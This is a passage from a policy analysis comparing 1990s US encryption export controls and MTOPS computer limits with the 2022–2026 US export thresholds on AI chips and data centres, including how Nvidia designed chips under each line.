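| $30–60 billion | Sales of associated computer systems at risk in 2000 | Computer Systems Policy Project |
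| $35–96 billion | Losses over five years from 1998 | Economic Strategy Institute |

Newspapers reported the largest figures. DRG (1996), in *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion*, copied a business brief to the Cypherpunks list. According to the brief, American companies would lose up to 30 per cent of their expected computer sales. This estimate assumes that customers who cannot get strong encryption will buy the whole computer system elsewhere. Some customers did, but others bought a word processor or a server for reasons that had little to do with encryption.

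The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, had a better claim to independence. Gillogly (1998), in *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*, reported that the lead author of the institute's study called it the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. The $35 billion in that headline was the study's low estimate, and the high estimate was $96 billion, or $140 billion including a key escrow system, according to McCullagh (1998), in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*.

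The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Its committee explained that lost sales were hard to identify. An American company might not bid for a contract because it expected to be refused a licence, or a foreign customer might not invite it to bid. A customer who chose a foreign supplier might have done so because of the price. The Software Publishers Association gave the committee specific cases, including a company that lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES products to a foreign firm, but nobody had a systematic way to add up such cases.

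Even an accurate count of lost sales would overstate the cost to the country. *Export Controls: Analysis of Economic Costs*, another Congressional Research Service report, explains that the economic loss is the lost gains from trade, which are usually a fraction of the lost sales. It cites estimates of $500 million to $14 billion for the direct loss from export controls in general. The Economic Strategy Institute's range works out to $7–19 billion a year for encryption alone, which is hard to reconcile with those estimates unless the institute was counting something broader.

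The estimates are therefore weak evidence of what the limits cost, but they can help explain why the government changed course. The committee thought that even if losses were only a few hundred million dollars a year, the lowest plausible figure, they would soon become significant. It also warned that a company that installed foreign software throughout its business would find it expensive to switch back. Officials who accepted this argument had a reason to act before they could measure the losses.

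### Pressure from Congress

Congress gave the administration a more immediate reason to act in September 1999. The Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act would have ended licensing for a wide range of encryption products after a 15-day review confirming that each worked as described. It would also have required the government to allow exports of strong products whenever comparable foreign ones were commercially available without effective restrictions. Diffie and Landau write that the bill had passed five House committees and was headed to the floor when the administration announced its own changes to the regulations. Because the administration made these changes itself, it kept the power to revise them later.

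The bill's prospects were still mixed. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees had reported much more restrictive versions, and the House Rules Committee had yet to choose which version the House would vote on. Hamre said that the Defense Department would ask the president to veto SAFE if it passed. CRS counts 258 co-sponsors for the original bill, a majority of the House but fewer than the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member voted. The Senate's PROTECT Act had only seven co-sponsors.

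He objected that the two bills would remove a "meaningful technical review" and any reporting of where products went. The administration's rule kept both and gave companies most of what they wanted on key length. That left Congress with little reason to continue, and neither bill went any further. A presidential election was also approaching, and Diffie and Landau note that Vice President Al Gore needed support from Silicon Valley. The bills and the campaign help explain the timing of the change, though Hamre denied that corporate pressure caused it.

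### Bernstein and the right to publish source code

The courts threatened a different part of the rules, the export licence requirement for publishing encryption source code. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish online the source code of an encryption program he had written. He argued that requiring a licence for this was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which the First Amendment allows only in narrow circumstances.

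A federal district court agreed with him, and in May 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld its decision by two votes to one. CRS sets out the reasoning:

1. Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so it counts as expression even though a computer can also run it.
2. Officials could refuse a licence on grounds as broad as national security and foreign policy, which placed almost no limit on their discretion.
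3. A licensing system for speech needs a fixed time limit and prompt review by a court, and the government must go to court and prove its case if it wants to suppress something. The encryption rules had none of these safeguards.

The dissenting judge thought source code was closer to conduct than to speech, because most people use it to protect their communications rather than to discuss cryptography. He also pointed out that the government did not restrict printed articles containing code, which suggested that it was targeting what software could do. The judge in Philip Karn's case had taken a similar view.

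In a mailing-list discussion, Reinhold (2014, *On 40-bit encryption*) responded to a claim that the ruling was the main cause of the new policy by noting that it concerned the publication of source code, not sales of finished products such as browsers. This is right about the court's reasoning on free speech. But the judges left in place an order that also covered finished software and hardware, because they could not separate the parts of the regulations that Bernstein had challenged from the rest. That gave the government a reason to worry about more than source code.

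The ruling never became a lasting precedent. On 30 September 1999, two weeks after the White House announcement, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The new export rule came out before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the original judges to reconsider. In February 2000 Commerce told Bernstein that he could post his code. That April, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court ruled that source code was protected speech but left open whether national security could justify restricting it.

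The litigation probably had its greatest influence on the source-code provisions. These provisions removed the restriction that Bernstein was challenging and let the government avoid a Supreme Court decision that might have gone against it. They also addressed a practical problem. Diffie and Landau explain that the old controls assumed a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer, whereas open-source software came from loose groups of programmers around the world. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreigners could easily add it.

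### Foreign governments and the NSA

Foreign competition affected the rules most visibly after January 2000. In June the European Union announced an end to encryption export controls among its members and a group of close partners. The Clinton administration responded in July, and in October the Bureau of Export Administration issued *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which has the same title as the January rule. The October rule removed the 30-day wait and the separate treatment of governments for exports to the 15 EU members and eight other countries. Vendors still had to submit their products for review but could ship them at once.

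European governments also had political reasons to depart from American encryption policy. In April 1999 a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries that intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying to help American companies, which the US government denied. According to Diffie and Landau, the affair united countries that had disagreed about encryption policy, and so weakened the common limits that American negotiators had won at Wassenaar in 1998.

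The change inside the NSA is harder to establish. Hamre's account suggests that the agency had come to accept stronger foreign encryption as long as it got money for other methods of interception. He told reporters that the Pentagon would need a large research programme and new tools, but would have needed them anyway. Diffie and Landau suggest another explanation, that the intelligence agencies lost enthusiasm for the policy as it shifted towards law enforcement. Officials had increasingly defended the controls in public as a way to catch criminals, so their proposals moved towards access under court orders, which did little for an agency that wanted to sift foreign traffic in bulk.

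Reinhold guessed that the NSA had realised it could collect a lot from the internet even when people used strong ciphers, because other parts of their systems would be weak. Hamre's remarks about new tools fit this guess, but an official who had lost the argument and was making the best of it could have said the same. Hamre's claim that the security agencies wrote the first draft therefore doesn't show whether they wanted the change or were trying to control its terms.

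The internet was probably the main reason the old limits became untenable, because millions of ordinary people now needed encryption and programmers could easily distribute it online. EFF's Deep Crack had also made it hard to argue that 56 bits was adequate protection. Congress and the approaching election then made further delay politically damaging, and the European decision led to the additional changes in 2000.

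### Did the limits delay strong encryption?

Even Diffie and Landau, who opposed American export controls on encryption, conclude that the controls prevented its widespread use for forty of their fifty years. But this is little evidence about the effect of key-length limits. They say that nearly all the demand for encryption after the Second World War was military, and the limits of 40 and 56 bits date from the 1990s, the decade in which they say the policy stopped working.

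The evidence for the 1990s is better. The National Research Council's *Synthesis, Findings, and Recommendations* (1996) repeats a committee's finding that the controls slowed the spread of encryption worldwide. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, so they could test the finding against secret information. The public evidence was that foreign alternatives were scarce and that more than half of world sales of information technology came from the United States. Supporters of the controls added that much of the traffic intelligence agencies intercepted was still unencrypted.

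The benefit depended on whom the agencies wanted to listen to. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and the committee acknowledged that some foreign targets already used encryption that was unbreakable in practice. Small companies and poorer governments were more likely to rely on commercial products. The limits therefore probably helped most against people who had given security little thought or could not afford to improve it.

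Encryption did not spread much faster after 2000, once the export limits were gone, which suggests that they were not the main obstacle. In a paper written that year and updated in 2005, Diffie and Landau described the share of the world's communications protected by encryption as "still minuscule". They blamed political opposition, the difficulty of adding encryption to existing systems, and the large investment needed before most users would benefit.

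### Did they weaken ordinary users?

The evidence of harm to ordinary users is more specific. The National Research Council's committee described several cases besides Netscape's:

- Microsoft shipped version 4 of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not.
- Kerberos, a program for checking the identity of network users, contained a small amount of code for keeping data secret. Most sites that distributed it removed all of the encryption code to avoid trouble with the export rules, including the part that checked identities.
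- Intruders apparently copied files from a multinational company's customer-support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site.

In a written statement to the committee in December 1995, the FBI conceded that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products in the United States. Some officials saw this as an advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that no law limited domestic encryption, and that the administration tried to influence it through the export rules, knowing that most companies didn't want to make two versions of a product.

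These cases do not show how many people lost data because of weak encryption, and the intelligence agencies have not shown how many messages they read. But both effects came about in the same way, because the limits determined what encryption was built into popular software that foreign targets and American users both used. An agency could not gain much from weak defaults abroad without leaving many people at home with them too.

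On this evidence, the limits probably delayed encryption in mass-market products by some years but did little to stop determined users. The public record does not show whether the intelligence gained justified the limits. On the broader policy, the committee concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and thought it inevitable in the long run.

### The 56-bit line today

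Encryption controls never disappeared entirely, and they still use a 56-bit threshold. The current Commerce Control List entry for encryption hardware, ECCN 5A002, covers products that use symmetric encryption with a key longer than 56 bits to keep data confidential. ECCN 5D002 covers the corresponding software. The main public-key thresholds are still the ones that Wassenaar members adopted in 1998. ECCN 5A002 also covers some newer public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers, with no minimum key length.

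Nearly every modern product that uses encryption exceeds the symmetric key-length threshold. In 1997 the government began work on the Advanced Encryption Standard, a replacement for DES with keys of 128 to 256 bits, which is now in general use. The threshold once separated freely exportable products from restricted ones, but it no longer separates weak commercial encryption from strong. It now mainly identifies products that use encryption at all, and other provisions determine what the exporter has to do.

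Few restrictions remain for most products. Mass-market goods such as phones and browsers move to a less restrictive entry, 5A992 or 5D992. Many others qualify for License Exception ENC, which lets companies export without applying for a licence. A Federal Register rule of 25 June 2010 replaced government review with self-classification for many products, so companies decide which category applies and report it to BIS. In 2021 BIS dropped the annual report for most mass-market products and the email notice for published source code that uses standard cryptography.

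Stricter conditions still apply to some network equipment, encryption chips, toolkits and products with non-standard cryptography. An exporter may have to ask BIS for a classification and wait 30 days, report sales twice a year, or get a licence for certain government customers. Exports to embargoed countries remain restricted. The government has largely stopped trying to delay the spread of strong encryption, but it has kept a way to learn about products that interest it. Hamre gave that reason for the reporting rules in 1999, when a reporter asked why officials cared where a product went after it left the country. He said they needed to understand what people were using so that they could develop tools to deal with it.

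## How have chip makers and regulators behaved around AI performance lines?

For more than six years, American software companies that did not promise key recovery faced the same 40-bit limit for easy exports. The US government has changed its limits on AI chips much more often. Since October 2022 it has replaced one of its two original tests, restricted a chip by private letter, allowed sales of a far stronger chip again and added a limit for whole data centres. Nvidia has responded to most of the restrictions with new chips that fall just under them.

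### October 2022: two tests, both required

In August 2022 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Two months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the requirement to any chip that met both of these tests:

- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, was 4,800 or more.
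- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) with other chips, not counting ordinary working memory.

The second figure measures interconnect speed. Developers train a large AI model on thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. If the links are slow, the chips wait. BIS apparently took both numbers from the A100, which scores 4,992 on the first test and transfers data at exactly 600 GB/s over Nvidia's own chip-to-chip link.

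A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so a maker could avoid the requirement by keeping the chip below either threshold. In November 2022 Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its link cut to 400 GB/s. The H800, which followed in March 2023, kept the H100's full rated processing performance, more than three times the 4,800 threshold, but its link also ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900. (*Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington research institute CSIS, gives 300 GB/s for the H800, which is also below the link-speed threshold.) Chinese designers who relied on Taiwanese factories had the same incentive, and Biren reportedly lowered the rated link speed of its BR100 from 640 to 576 GB/s.

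CSIS argues that the interconnect test was easy to get around because makers could understate a chip's speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could raise later. The rule closed off the second method, at least on paper, by also covering chips "programmable to have" the higher speed. The 1992 encryption criteria had similarly required vendors to stop customers from lengthening their keys. Understating the speed was a more realistic risk, since the rule relied on the highest figure in the maker's own manual or brochure. But Nvidia needed neither method, because the rule let it sell a chip that really was slower in one respect.

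The slower link hampered buyers but did not prevent serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using software its engineers had written to reduce the time lost to communication between chips.

### October 2023: density replaces interconnect

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said that unrestricted chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to restricted ones. BIS dropped the interconnect test. (One reply to a public comment says BIS kept it, but the new control text does not contain it.) A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was now enough on its own to restrict a chip, so data-centre chips like the A800 and H800 needed a licence.

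Removing the interconnect test created another loophole, because a maker could divide a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, and a buyer could order more of them. BIS added the performance density test, which divides TPP by die area, to prevent this.

Nvidia's A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04. If Nvidia had split the design into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664 and the same density. All three would still have needed a licence, because the density limit for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 is 5.92. Four equal chips, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would not have needed one, but a buyer would have had to connect four times as many chips.

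BIS kept the 4,800 line for all chips and added a 1,600 line for dense ones. CSIS describes this less precisely as lowering the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600. BIS also created a tier of less powerful chips that exporters could send to China after notifying it. BIS and other agencies had 25 days to object.

The new formula, TPP, also clarified how to measure an operation's bit length, by counting only the bits in the numbers being multiplied. The 2022 rule used the longest input or output. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and write the result in 32 bits, so the same chip could score twice as high depending on how an exporter read the rule. Commenters also complained that the industry had no standard definition of an "operation".

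BIS gave companies 30 days before most of the rule took effect. It had rejected longer notice because Chinese buyers could use the time to stockpile. But six days after announcing the rule, the government told Nvidia that the requirement for its main data-centre chips applied immediately.

### The exemption for gaming chips

The density test could have restricted many graphics cards made for video games, because modern gaming chips are small and fast. BIS therefore exempted chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres and had a TPP below 4,800.

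Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, failed the second condition because its advertised speed gives it a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China, with 11 per cent fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,708, 2 per cent below the line. The 4090D's density is about 7.7, so it would have needed a licence if Nvidia had sold it for data centres.

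Under the 2023 rule, an exporter could still ship a gaming chip over 4,800 to China after the 25-day notification, unless the government objected or the buyer was military. Nvidia evidently preferred to sell a slower card that didn't require notification.

The exemption depends partly on the use the maker intended, but buyers can use the chip for something else. A gaming card performs the same calculations in a server as in a home computer, and technology sites reported in late 2023 that Chinese workshops were rebuilding RTX 4090s to fit into servers. Gaming cards do have disadvantages for training, including less memory and no fast link between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked how to refine the conditions to exempt more chips that would not raise concerns about training large AI systems.

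### The H20 and a limit by letter

Nvidia's main data-centre chip for China after the 2023 rule was the H20, which it began selling in early 2024. It uses the same large die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic circuitry switched off. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. Its density, which is TPP divided by the die area of 814 square millimetres, is 2.9. A density of 3.2 would have put it in the lower tier even with a TPP under 2,400. The large die helped Nvidia because the density formula includes the area of disabled circuits.

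The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's rated processing performance. With the interconnect test gone, however, Nvidia could give it a full 900 GB/s link. It also reads from memory faster, at 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. Memory speed matters most when a trained model is generating text, because the chip must read much of the model from memory for each new word or part of a word. The H20 was therefore a poor substitute for the H100 in training but good for running finished models.

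According to CSIS, regulators had underestimated the importance of memory when they designed the controls. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory used in AI chips. That rule covered memory sold separately, not the memory built into an H20.

At a defence conference in December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the performance line to enable AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Sixteen months later, in April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use. AMD, its main American competitor, also needed a licence for its own China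 chip, the MI308.

The government then reversed itself. In July 2025 Nvidia said officials had promised to license the H20, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chip sales to China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about possible tracking functions in the H20 and discouraging companies from buying it, so few sales followed.

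None of this changed the published TPP and density figures, but a company that had followed them exactly could no longer use them to determine what it could sell. Nvidia still designed to the new limit, as far as anyone could identify it. Its next card for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, reportedly had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit cited in press reports.

### Ceilings drawn above the H200

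On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, and the United States had kept the H100 from China since 2022. The January 2026 rule put the decision into the regulations, setting ceilings of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth for case-by-case review.

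BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the ceilings fit them closely. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,918, less than half a per cent below the limit. Nvidia's next-generation B200 exceeds both ceilings, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s. Officials seem to have picked the chips and then set the limits around them, as they probably did with the A100 in 2022.

The rule also makes it hard to design a new chip that qualifies. The total TPP of a model's shipments to China may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, and exporters must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. These conditions would have excluded the H800 and the H20 regardless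 of their performance.

BIS now requires an independent laboratory to test a sample from each shipment, rather than relying on the maker's published specifications. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, so chips shipped to China directly from a third country still face a presumption of denial. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year.

The table lists the chips with the performance lines that applied to them. The chips' TPP figures are based on their makers' published speeds without sparsity.

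| Date | Line or chip | TPP | Other figure | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Line: both tests | 4,800 | Interconnect 600 GB/s | Licence if a chip reaches both |
| | A100 | 4,992 | Interconnect 600 GB/s | Licence |
| | H100 | 15,824 | Interconnect 900 GB/s | Licence |
| November 2022 | A800 | 4,992 | Interconnect 400 GB/s | Free until October 2023 |
| March 2023 | H800 | 15,824 | Interconnect 400 GB/s | Free until October 2023 |
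| October 2023 | Upper line | 4,800, or 1,600 if dense | Density 5.92 | Licence for data-centre chips |
| October 2023 | Lower tier | 2,400, or 1,600 if denser | Density 1.6 or 3.2 | Notification |
| December 2023 | RTX 4090D | 4,708 | Density 7.7 | Exempt as a gaming chip |
| Early 2024 | H20 | 2,368 | Density 2.9 | Free until April 2025 |
| April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | None | H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth | Licence |
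| January 2026 | Ceilings for case-by-case review | 21,000 | Memory 6,500 GB/s | Licence possible below both |
| | H200 | 15,824 | Memory 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| | MI325X | 20,918 | Memory 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review |

### A line for whole data centres

A Chinese company that could not buy a controlled chip could still rent one in another country. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley explains that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Companies built businesses on this interpretation. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the Singapore company Megaspeed put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the capacity to large Chinese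 technology firms.

In its October 2023 rule, BIS had already cited reports of Chinese companies using chips in foreign data centres, and asked cloud providers how it might regulate them. It eventually responded with the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which introduced the limit of 12 million TPP for customers headquartered in China, other embargoed countries or Macau, and for those companies' foreign subsidiaries. The limit applies to data centres anywhere in the world.

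The threshold equals about 760 H100s or H200s, but only about 330 B200s.

DeepSeek's training run, one of the leading Chinese runs of 2024, used 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32.4 million, 2.7 times the threshold. The company reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, which took those chips about 57 days. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated purpose, which is to undermine the ability of such companies to train advanced models with American chips. A customer just under the threshold, with about 760 chips of the same speed, could still repeat DeepSeek's run in about five months at equal efficiency, though it would have far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips or more that the largest developers now use.

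Morrison Foerster describes several provisions against avoidance:

- Officials add up the computing power of linked data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources and work as a unified whole.
- The requirement can also apply later, if an operator switches chips from permitted customers to restricted ones.
- Putting an American chip into a foreign-made server does not remove it from the rule, however small its share of the server's value.

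These provisions still leave operators room to stay under the line. An operator could provide 11 million TPP to Chinese customers at each of two sites that share no work, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves these customers. Operators would do this by changing contracts and network connections, which are easier to change than a chip's circuits and harder for an outsider to inspect.

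*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of past rentals contestable, which is understandable given BIS's earlier opinions.

BIS had limited combined performance before. Since October 2022 it had restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers, defined partly by a combined speed of at least 100,000 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 used combined TPP instead. One exception in that rule let a single recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That limit counted chips delivered to a buyer, whereas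 the new one counts computing power provided to certain customers. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the new rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted the rule and the White House had overruled the department. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

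### The rules in force in December 2026

Four sets of numerical lines now matter most:

| Line | What it decides | In force since |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 with a density of 5.92 | Whether a data-centre chip falls in the upper tier of 3A090 and needs a licence for the listed countries | November 2023 |
| TPP of 4,800 for chips not designed or marketed for data centres | Whether 3A090 applies to them at all | November 2023 |
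| TPP of 21,000 and memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s | Whether a direct export to China can get case-by-case review | January 2026 |
| 12,000,000 TPP in total | Whether supplying a data centre with customers from China or other embargoed countries needs a licence | November 2026 |

The list of countries for the first performance line grew by five in November 2026. Stan writes that exporters supplying American-headquartered companies in those five countries do not need a licence but must report the sales every month. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, so the data-centre threshold could still change.

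The BIS due-diligence rule of January 2025 deals with chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. A factory must generally presume that an advanced chip is a data-centre chip over the upper line unless its designer is approved or authorised. A designer therefore cannot get a chip made just by stating a low TPP or calling it a gaming product. The November 2026 rule reduced the ways to overcome this presumption.

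### Did the 2023 line end lawful redesign?

Nvidia kept designing chips under the line after the 2023 rule, although by one account the rule ended most of that work and smuggling took its place. The rule did end sales of the A800 and H800, but Nvidia brought out the RTX 4090D within three months and the H20 soon after. These products sold well. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, Nvidia made $4.6 billion from the H20 before the letter stopped sales.

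The 2023 rule did reduce how much performance a redesigned chip could keep. The H800 had all of the H100's rated processing performance, while the H20 had 15 per cent, a much more serious restriction for training large models. The H20's success came largely from running finished models, a use for which the line measured the wrong thing. The April 2025 letter and the January 2026 sales conditions did more than the 2023 line to discourage special chips for China.

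The second half of the account is also incomplete. Smugglers brought restricted chips into China in large numbers, and CSIS cites reports of single orders worth more than $100 million. But the smuggling started before the 2023 rule. Traders were already selling A100s in Shenzhen while Nvidia could still lawfully export the A800. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without breaking American export law, at least as BIS then interpreted it. Both routes gave them access to full-strength chips, which the H20 could not replace for training.

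### How this differs from export-grade encryption

Like Netscape with its export browser, Nvidia took a strong product and weakened the part that the government measured. But in Netscape's case, the government wanted companies to export 40-bit products. The NSA had agreed to the key length and the State Department had named the ciphers, so a warning like Raimondo's would have made little sense to a software company in 1992. Chip regulators, by contrast, objected when Nvidia designed to the limit they had set.

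Chip designers also had more choices than encryption vendors. If a symmetric cipher had no attack faster than trying every key, the number of secret bits largely determined how hard it was to break, and a vendor could not make up for a short key by improving something else. A chip's processing speed, interconnect speed, memory bandwidth and die area all affect its usefulness, so Nvidia could reduce the measured quantity and keep or increase the others. BIS therefore kept changing what it measured as well as where it set the line.

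Chip makers and regulators also moved faster than in the 1990s. Nvidia had the A800 ready within about a month of the first rule, and BIS restricted it within a year. The H20 lasted longer, about eighteen months from the 2023 rule to the letter. The 40-bit limit for companies without a key-recovery plan stayed in place from July 1992 until the end of 1998, and every major change loosened it. Chip controls have been both tightened and loosened. A Chinese buyer could lawfully obtain an H800 in mid-2023, nothing close to it in 2024, and an H200 with a licence in 2026.

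The small number of AI chip suppliers helps explain how quickly officials could close gaps in the rules. Letters to Nvidia and AMD covered most of the American supply. A December 1997 survey had found 963 American encryption products, so writing to every vendor after each policy change would have been impractical. Letters also let the government change the effective limit on chips without publishing a new one. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on the H20, even though the chip met every published limit. Encryption vendors faced similar uncertainty in the 1990s, when the National Research Council found that they had few clear guidelines for designing an exportable product.

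## Does a fixed number age the same way for chips as for keys?

A program with a 40-bit key ran the same way in 1998 as in 1992, but it protected its user less because faster computers let attackers find the key more cheaply. By contrast, a chip rated just below a performance cutoff will do as many calculations per second in five years as it does now. As makers release faster chips, it will rank lower among them, and more ordinary products will exceed the cutoff.

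| | Fixed key-length limit | Fixed chip cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| The permitted product | Protects its user less each year | Works as before, but falls behind newer chips |
| Products above the line | Those that still protect their users | At first the leading chips, later consumer devices |
| Who wants a higher number | Customers who need security, and their suppliers | Makers of ordinary products, and officials who would have to license them |

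Both limits therefore come under pressure to rise. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of the Western export-control group of the Cold War, found that the group's control lists grew because officials kept adding technologies. A performance cutoff covers more products as chips get faster, even if officials add nothing. The United States learned this in the 1990s, when it limited exports of computers by speed as well as exports of encryption by key length.

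### The MTOPS limits

The measure was millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. A higher figure meant more raw speed in principle, but it did not show how well a machine would run a given program, as the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, pointed out in 1998. (It is now the Government Accountability Office.)

From January 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies in Tier 1 could buy any computer, and exports to Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, were almost impossible. Most of the argument concerned Tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) explained the performance limits. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available within two years, and they had found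 a significant number of strategic uses for machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above. They wanted a policy that would last 18 to 24 months.

The table shows the level above which an exporter needed a licence for Tier 3.

| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 |
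| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | The same |

The 1996 limits on computer exports lasted three and a half years, about twice as long as planned. The civilian limit then rose 27-fold in 30 months. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold.

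### The ordinary machines that reached the line

In June 1999 Intel vice-president Michael Maibach told a Senate committee that the Pentium III ran at about 1,200 MTOPS and that Intel's next processor, due the following year, would reach 5,622. Intel was shipping roughly two million processors a week through more than 50,000 distributors and dealers (Maibach (1999), in *Prepared Testimony of Mr. Michael C. Maibach*). One of the new chips would have put a computer over the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military buyers. Speaking for a coalition of computer companies, Maibach asked for a limit of 12,300 MTOPS, and two weeks later the White House announced that limit for civilian buyers.

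Apple released the Power Mac G4 that August, before all the new limits had taken effect. TechJunkie rates the 450-megahertz model at 2,775 MTOPS. Apple advertised it as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon. The actual restriction was milder than the ban on sales to 50 countries that Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* describes. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) let civilian buyers in Tier 3 receive a G4 without a licence, but until 23 January 2000 the exporter had to notify the government first. If an agency objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. Military buyers needed one in any case.

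Japan had a similar problem with a games console. In April 2000 its trade ministry required permits to export Sony's PlayStation 2 because parts of the machine processed images fast enough to be useful in missile guidance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. The permit applied to shipments worth more than $472. A console cost $376, so a traveller could take one abroad without a permit, but not two. *Loosened Controls* (Hong, 2000) reported that the ministry had already restricted the console in March because of its encryption and was simplifying the procedure by mid-April.

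Other numbers did not change for years. In 2006, a separate American limit for countries accused of supporting terrorism was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985, so it covered practically every computer on sale. This may have suited the government for countries under a near-embargo. But officials admitted that while raising the main limit they had "repeatedly overlooked" another old figure, a 500 MTOPS level in a rule about processing licence applications.

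### What the auditors found

In 1998 GAO found that Tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction, and American manufacturers reported losing no sales there to foreign competitors. These findings do not support the claim that foreign competition made the limits pointless. The pressure on the limits at that point came mainly from the industry's own mass-market products.

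Two years later the auditors judged the system ineffective, partly because many uncontrolled computers could be clustered, or linked to work as one. Another reason was the performance measure, MTOPS. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) explained that MTOPS depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and left out memory retrieval times and the connections between processors. Experts convened by the Defense Department in 1997 had found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. AI chip regulators later had the same trouble with memory and interconnect speed.

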